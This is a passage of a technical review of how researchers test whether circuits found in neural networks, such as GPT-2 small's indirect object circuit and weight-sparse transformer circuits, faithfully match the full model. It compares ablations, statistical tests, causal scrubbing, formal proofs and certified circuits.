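With a margin of 0.005, 1,049 independent tests give 95% confidence in a bound on the 99th percentile. Results on the remaining 1% of prompts could be much worse. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it gives no assurance about a new kind of prompt.

### Repeating the recipient's name

The proposed indirect object mechanism discards any name that occurs twice. It should therefore make more errors when the prompt also repeats the recipient's name, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the apple. On prompts like this, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When they added another mention of the giver instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. Repetition thus affects the model as the mechanism implies, although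 the model still usually gets the answer right.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on prompts unlike those used to select it. They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Mentions of the recipient | Model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
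|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit kept finding the recipient while the model became less sure. Nainani and colleagues traced this apparent generalisation to how the circuit was tested. The original circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. The heads that detect repetition receive real input only from the second mention of the giver, and the test replaces their input from the other names with averages. The circuit can therefore detect that the giver, John, is repeated but not that the recipient, Mary, is, so it always suppresses John.

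Attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads (layer 8, head 6) attends about equally to the repeated mentions of both names. In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to the giver's as to the other name's. The ablation in effect gives the circuit information about which name is wrong. This was undetectable on the original prompts because the giver's was the only repeated name.

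Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges for the second mention of the recipient and another 10 for the third. With three mentions, the extra edges reduced the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's from 1.95 to 0.25. With two mentions, the improvement was small: the circuit's logit difference went from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it. The reuse of all the heads is good evidence that the model applies much of the same machinery to the new prompts, but weaker evidence that the new circuits are complete, because the search measured effects in the intact model and could have missed backup components.

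The proposed algorithm, "discard any repeated name", also can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names in the new prompts. The model did better when the recipient's name came first, and one previous-token head responded mainly to whichever name appeared first, but the algorithm doesn't depend on order.

How researchers define a circuit's edges may affect whether it overshoots on these prompts. Rai and colleagues also tested prompts that repeat the recipient's name. The circuit they found by direct patching on ordinary prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.95 on these prompts, compared with 0.94 on ordinary ones. Their edges connect components at every token position, so information about the recipient's repetition could still reach the heads that detect it. That probably explains the better match, although the two studies calculate faithfulness differently.

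### Why a circuit fails on new inputs

A failed transfer has at least three possible explanations:

- **The model switches mechanism.** The circuit may be correct for the old prompts, but the model handles the new ones in another way.
- **The circuit omits parts.** The model uses the same mechanism on both kinds of prompt, but the new ones need parts that had little or no effect on the old ones.
- **The circuit never matched the model.** It reached the same answers by another route, and the old prompts didn't expose the difference. The circuit that copies the first name is an example.

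Before choosing among these, researchers should check whether the full model still succeeds on the new prompts. If it fails, a faithful circuit should fail in the same way, so researchers should compare the two outputs instead of counting the circuit's correct answers. The usual faithfulness score can also become meaningless when the full model does hardly better than the empty circuit, because the denominator m(G) − m(∅) is then close to zero and small changes produce very large scores. Rai and colleagues excluded one pair for this reason, because resampling its test prompts could change the score by about 1.2.

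If the full model succeeds, three further tests help to separate the explanations. The table gives the results that each one predicts.

| Explanation | Ablate the circuit's parts in the full model on new prompts | Add parts found on new prompts to the circuit | Compare activations in circuit and model on old prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model switches mechanism | Little effect | Many additions needed | Similar |
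| Circuit omits parts | Large effect | A few additions are enough | Similar |
| Circuit never matched | Large or small effect | May restore the output by another route | Different |

The ablation test should focus on parts that are specific to the mechanism, such as the name movers. Almost any task may need the first MLP block, so damage from removing it wouldn't show that the mechanism is the same. Backup components can also make an important part look unnecessary. The difference between a new mechanism and an omission is one of degree, since a circuit that needs ten more edges has changed less than one that needs a different set of heads.

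The repeated-name prompts fit the omission explanation best. The model still usually succeeds on them, and the same heads still matter. The missing edges carry information from a word that wasn't in the original prompts, so searching those prompts could not have found these edges.

The entity-binding failure is harder to classify. Qwen2.5-7B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at each of the three positions for which Rai and colleagues report its accuracy, so a general failure of the model is unlikely. But they did not remove the first-position circuit from the full model and test what remained on questions about the eighth and last object. Without that test, it is unclear whether the model uses a different mechanism for that object or the same mechanism with a few different inputs.

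Failure in both directions doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either, although Rai and colleagues treat it as their strongest evidence that they do. The same heads might handle both versions of a task but receive their input through different edges in each. A circuit found on either version would include the shared heads but only that version's input edges, so it would fail on the other version even though the heads do the same job in both.

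A researcher could repeat the ablation test on the necklace and kiss prompts alone. If the model used another mechanism there, ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads would do less damage than on prompts about a drink or a computer. If the damage were similar, the researcher could then restore the missing parts to the circuit one group at a time to see which groups bring back the recipient's name.

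## Tests of whether a circuit runs the full model's computation

A circuit may fail on new inputs because it never matched the model, but the failure can have other causes. A more direct test is to compare what each part does in the circuit with what it does in the full model. This is easiest in networks trained to be interpretable. A replication of one project that trained such networks found small, clear and accurate circuits that nonetheless worked differently from the models they came from.

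### Networks with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can trace where its input comes from.

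"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" introduces 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a learned mask selected which nodes to keep. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of one entry in the residual stream. The mask was trained to minimise the task error plus a penalty for each node kept, with removed nodes fixed at their average activation. At the same task error, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

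The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block produces one signal that shows where the opening quotation mark is and another that gives its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

The best evidence that these circuits match the full model is that one of them correctly predicted an error the model makes. In the circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list, an attention head measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all earlier tokens. A long list should dilute that average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned sparse model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only reproduced the model's answers on the original prompts would have been unlikely to predict this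 error.

### The replication

In a 2026 replication, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although on one task only some of them did. Four other results suggested that the circuits were unfaithful.

The first test used a nonsense task. In the original task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo ran," and continues with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar error. The model had never learned to answer this way, so pruning must have assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do something else. It is somewhat reassuring that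 the nonsense circuit had to be about three times as large, but 30 nodes is still very few.

This result applies mainly to searches that, like this one, score circuits on correct answers. A search that scores them on matching the full model's output would reject a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform. The other three problems can arise with either kind of search.

The second result was that the circuit for the real pronoun task lacked one of the full model's attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit kept that head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading this circuit would miss the step in which the full model finds the name.

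Third, some nodes played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for the question-mark task, one node separated questions from statements, but its activation at the end of a sentence didn't separate them in the full model. In another circuit, a node's final activation depended on the gender of the first name, but it didn't in the full model.

The fourth result concerned generalisation in a simplified indirect object task, where a prompt such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" should continue with "her". Every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The two rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it couldn't have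 relied on the second rule.

The researcher pruned this model 100 times, changing only the mask's starting values and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough error. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, but others generalised much better.

### How normalisation can amplify a remnant

LayerNorm probably helps small circuits pass these tests. It divides the residual stream by its length, so when an ablation shortens the stream, LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has length 10. The signal after LayerNorm is 2/10 = 0.2. A circuit with only three of these nodes adds 0.3, but if removing everything else shortens the stream to 1, the signal after LayerNorm is 0.3/1 = 0.3, which is stronger than the full model's.

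To prevent this, the researcher recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the circuit. The three nodes in the example would then contribute only 0.03. Circuits became much larger at the same task error, as this explanation predicts. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the wider of two models generalised better with fixed divisors, but those from the narrower one generalised worse. The researcher had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky setting could have affected all 100 runs.

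These results weaken one of the arguments of Gao and colleagues, who acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages can produce unusual activations but argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a random ablation, but a search compares many masks and keeps the ones that work, so it can select the rare cases in which unusual activations help.

### What the replication leaves open

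The researcher concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but did not conclude that sparse training is. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports judging the two separately. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

Unlike the original work, the replication also replaced removed nodes with zeros, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits than averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but about 100 nodes larger for the pronoun task. We therefore don't know how common these failures are in the circuits Gao and colleagues published.

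Another check gave an ambiguous result. The researcher ablated each node separately in the full model and counted how many of the 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit examined did poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most text and hard to interpret, so they may only supply something like a constant that later parts of the model depend on.

A successful search for a circuit doesn't show whether the full model uses the mechanism found or the search itself created it, so the circuit needs another test. One reader objected to the use of earlier work on masks in random networks, arguing that we can still learn what a circuit does by examining it, even if a large enough random network will contain a subnetwork that works. The objection is partly right, because a search that sometimes creates mechanisms can also find real ones.

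### Changing the ablation and the measure

The simplest further test is to repeat the usual test with a different ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six choices in designing an ablation: how large the parts are; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy or restore a signal; and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently.

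The 87% score for the indirect object circuit came from replacing heads with average activations at specified positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every token position. The version with edges at specified positions, which is closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, had a median score well over 100%.

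A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing by the model's result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. In real data, scores on some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

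The replacement activations also affect which parts of a circuit a test can detect. Activations from a matched prompt preserve whatever the two prompts share. For example, one of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing activations with their average over general text removes the name information, so it can detect that part.

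A circuit that scores well under several types of ablation is less likely to depend on one favorable choice of replacement activations. But these scores all compare outputs, so a circuit that reaches the right answers through a different computation from the full model's could still score well on all of them.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% means little without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests to answer this, along with three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

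- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half the prompts, within a margin of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than most edges from random paths added to the circuit.

The tests covered two compiled programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Among the four, the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit completes documentation for a Python function.

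| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs' results are a useful check on the tests. Consistent with the minimality failures, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness.

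Passing the equivalence or independence test is harder to interpret. A circuit passes each test unless there is strong evidence against it, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass.

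The circuits did better in the comparison with random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits containing 30% of the model. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model.

A circuit can beat such large random circuits just by keeping many necessary edges, even if it also contains useless edges or lacks a backup. Suppose a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9. The random circuit will contain all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With 100 necessary edges, the figure falls to about 0.003%.

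*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) finds circuits by splitting each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, then carrying both through the later layers. The paper reports that these circuits are more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. This is good evidence that the search found something relevant to the task, but not that the circuit preserves the model's mechanism.

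Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. For the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks, patching the circuit alone did more damage than patching the entire model. The effect disappeared when they patched with zeros instead. They concluded that such damage isn't enough to establish a circuit's quality.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

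Causal scrubbing tests both the choice of parts and the explanation of what they do. According to Gao and colleagues, if two activations of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them should not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, any activation it takes on ordinary text should be an acceptable replacement.

If a head in the proposed indirect object mechanism only signals which position holds the repeated name, its activation on a prompt about John and Mary should be interchangeable with its activation on a prompt about Tom and Anna, provided that the repeated name is in the same position. If the swap makes the model choose the wrong name, the head must carry other information that the model uses, such as the identity of the name.

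An interchange intervention instead swaps in the activation from a prompt where the proposed variable has a different value and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the example, an activation that marks the other position as repeated should make the model output the other name. Gao and colleagues did something similar with a sparse model trained to mirror an ordinary one. They changed a channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, and that model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second experiment, on the punctuation after "while True", the predicted change was weaker.

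These swaps could have exposed the replication's unfaithful nodes. If someone labelled a node "gender of the first name" from its activations in the pruned circuit, swapping values according to that label in the full model would probably not produce the predicted answers.

The original sparse circuits don't fully satisfy causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues say that some of their tasks meet its first condition but many don't, and that the second condition was much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages. They still think full confidence in a circuit requires some version of causal scrubbing.

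Causal scrubbing can also require too much computation, because its most detailed form treats every path from input to output separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip attention, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths in total. Treating queries, keys and values separately would add more. Researchers therefore have to group paths or sample them.

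The choice of replacement values also affects whether a test detects parts omitted from the circuit. Suppose two omitted parts write s and −s, where s varies between prompts. If both replacements come from the same other prompt, they still cancel and the output doesn't change. If they come from different prompts, they no longer cancel, so the output changes and the test detects the omission.

### Removing only some of the other parts

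Another reply to the replication came from a researcher who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler components. The researcher argued that a search over a large graph can get almost any output from a few nodes by removing sets of important parts whose effects cancel in the right way. To fix this, the researcher suggested ablating random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or subsets chosen adversarially to do the most damage.

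The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it by setting the switch i to 0 for each outside part. The random version gives each outside part its own random value of i between 0 and 1, and the output should stay close to the full model's for every choice of values. In the earlier four-part example, the circuit made of a and b scores 4.2 on the usual test, close to the full model's 4.0, because removing c and removing d have nearly opposite effects. Removing only one of them gives 5.3 or 2.9, which shows that the circuit leaves out parts that affect the output.

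Leaving some parts outside the circuit active also keeps the residual stream closer to its normal length. The commenter argues that this removes the need to fix the normalisation divisors.

An adversary that could choose a different ablation for each prompt might exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one ablation pattern for a whole batch of prompts.

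These tests don't detect a backup mechanism that the circuit leaves out. If mechanisms A and B can each do the task and the circuit contains only A, removing any part of B has no effect, so finding B requires damaging A.

### Networks with a known answer

A circuit search is easier to judge when the researcher knows the correct circuit. Edge Pruning, for example, exactly recovered the circuits of two compiled programs. But even in a compiled program, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation used.

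In the program that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only token positions to an attention head. These are the same on every prompt, so replacing them with values from another prompt has no effect, but replacing them with zeros removes the information. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the circuit, but the three search methods they compared used or approximated activations from other prompts, and none fully recovered the circuit. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the searches, all three recovered it perfectly.

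The compiled program still uses the position information, though, so the smaller circuit correctly explains only what varies between prompts. A circuit can therefore match the "correct" one without capturing everything the model computes.

Compiled programs are also much tidier than trained networks, so the benchmark InterpBench uses small transformers trained to implement a known circuit. To run a related test on methods that locate stored information, researchers can train only a small, chosen set of weights on a new piece of text, then check whether the method picks out those weights. These tests measure how reliable a method is when the answer is known. They provide less assurance about a language model whose training may have produced backup and overlapping mechanisms that the test network lacks.

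By contrast, the language models in the MIB benchmark learned their tasks in the ordinary way, but the benchmark's two main measures use only outputs. Both EAP-IG and Zhang and Wang's curvature correction do well on these measures. But in the four-part example, either measure would favour the circuit with a and b over the one with a and c, even though c has a larger effect than b in the full model. Doing well on MIB is therefore a reason to prefer a search method when the goal is to reproduce outputs, but only indirect evidence that the method finds the right mechanism.

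### Proofs over a range of inputs

Ordinary tests check a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range. For every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples, they require

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where C(z) and G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the model and δ is the tolerance. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input. A program for verifying neural networks then either proves that the outputs cannot differ by more than δ or fails to do so. They remove parts one at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

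They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled images. Robustness in the table is how often the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. It was always 100% for the proved circuits.

| Images | Robustness of ordinary circuits | Parts in ordinary circuit | Parts in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
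| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than half a second each. Adding a few parts made the circuits robust, so their small size wasn't the main reason they had failed. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues varied the replacement activations instead of the input. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements were robust in only 33% to 63% of cases.

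The proofs currently work only for small image networks. They cover only small changes to chosen images, so they don't show what happens on a new kind of input, such as a prompt with a different structure.

Two circuits can match the model on every input and still compute the answer in different ways. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂, which is the output. The first node alone gives the same output. So do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful on all four possible inputs, and removing any node from either would make it unfaithful.

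We can distinguish these circuits from the network's actual computation by removing different subsets of the other nodes. If we keep the first node and restore only the second, the output becomes x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. The second circuit fails if we restore only the first node. Only the full network and the circuit containing the first five nodes stay correct whichever outside nodes we restore. The sixth node makes no difference because it is always 0.

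Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They show that requiring both of their guarantees can ensure monotonicity under certain conditions on the ranges of inputs and activations. A single pass of greedy removal then reaches a circuit from which no set of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful. Without monotonicity, greedy removal can stop too early. In the example, it can remove only the sixth node. After that, removing any one of the first five makes the circuit unfaithful, although removing the second through fifth together would not.

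The smallest faithful circuit can leave out backups, because if parts A and B are interchangeable, it contains only one of them. One of Hadad and colleagues' algorithms also looks for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes a faithful circuit impossible. Neither A nor B is a blocking set alone, but together they are, so the blocking set includes the backup that the smallest circuit leaves out. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts.

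### Certificates of stability

A different guarantee concerns the data used to choose a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat a search 1,000 times, deleting each example with some probability p each time. They keep a part only if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision would be the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

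r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With their default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On the indirect object task, they reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. When the researchers repeated the search on shifted image datasets, the certified circuits also overlapped more than ordinary ones on most of the datasets.

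But a stable circuit doesn't necessarily match the model. On an especially difficult set of photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits are therefore unfaithful to the full model on those images, though Anani and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as better generalisation. The accuracy measure is also lenient because it tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

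Certification can also make a circuit less complete. If the model needs at least one of A and B, and each run keeps one of them at random, each appears in about half the runs. Neither reaches the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit excludes both.

### Which test would catch which failure

The table matches the tests with four problems described earlier. Saturation here means an important part's gradient score was too low, so the search left it out. Non-uniqueness means a different circuit would pass equally well.

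| Test | Saturation | Missing backup | Non-uniqueness | Dependence on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several ablations and measures | If the output changes | No | No | No |
| Comparison with random circuits | If faithfulness falls far enough | No | Only if random circuits often pass | No |
| Removing the circuit from the model | Sometimes | If the backup can work alone | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing and interchange | Usually | Only if the swaps disable the main part | Partly | Only for the prompts included |
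| Random or adversarial ablation outside the circuit | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Known circuits or planted information | Tests the search method | If the test network has one | Tests the search method | If the test includes new inputs |
| MIB's output measures | If the output changes | No | No | No |
| Proof over a range of inputs | If the output changes | Only with blocking sets | No | Within the range |
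| Certificate of stability | No | No | Detects unstable choices | For small changes to the dataset |

Saturation is the easiest to detect, because removing the part reveals its effect. Researchers can also check for it before building the circuit. Zhang and Wang show that the relative error of an attribution score lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where R is their reliability score and α, when below 1, limits the effect of terms beyond curvature. Their guarantee for a group of parts covers the sum of the parts' separate effects, but not the effect of removing them together.

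Backups and cancellation need damage in different places. Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes sets of parts from inside the circuit, which can reveal a backup. Random ablation removes parts outside it, which can reveal a cancellation. One test can do both if S is any set of parts in the whole model and the gap

|m(C without S) − m(G without S)|

has to stay small. As before, choosing A as S exposes a missing backup B. If the circuit contains a and b and S is c, the circuit still scores 4.2 while the model rises to 5.3. Both gaps are large, although the circuits look faithful when S is empty. The number of possible sets is far too large to try them all, so a researcher would have to sample them or let an adversary search for bad ones, and then repeat the test on new kinds of prompt.
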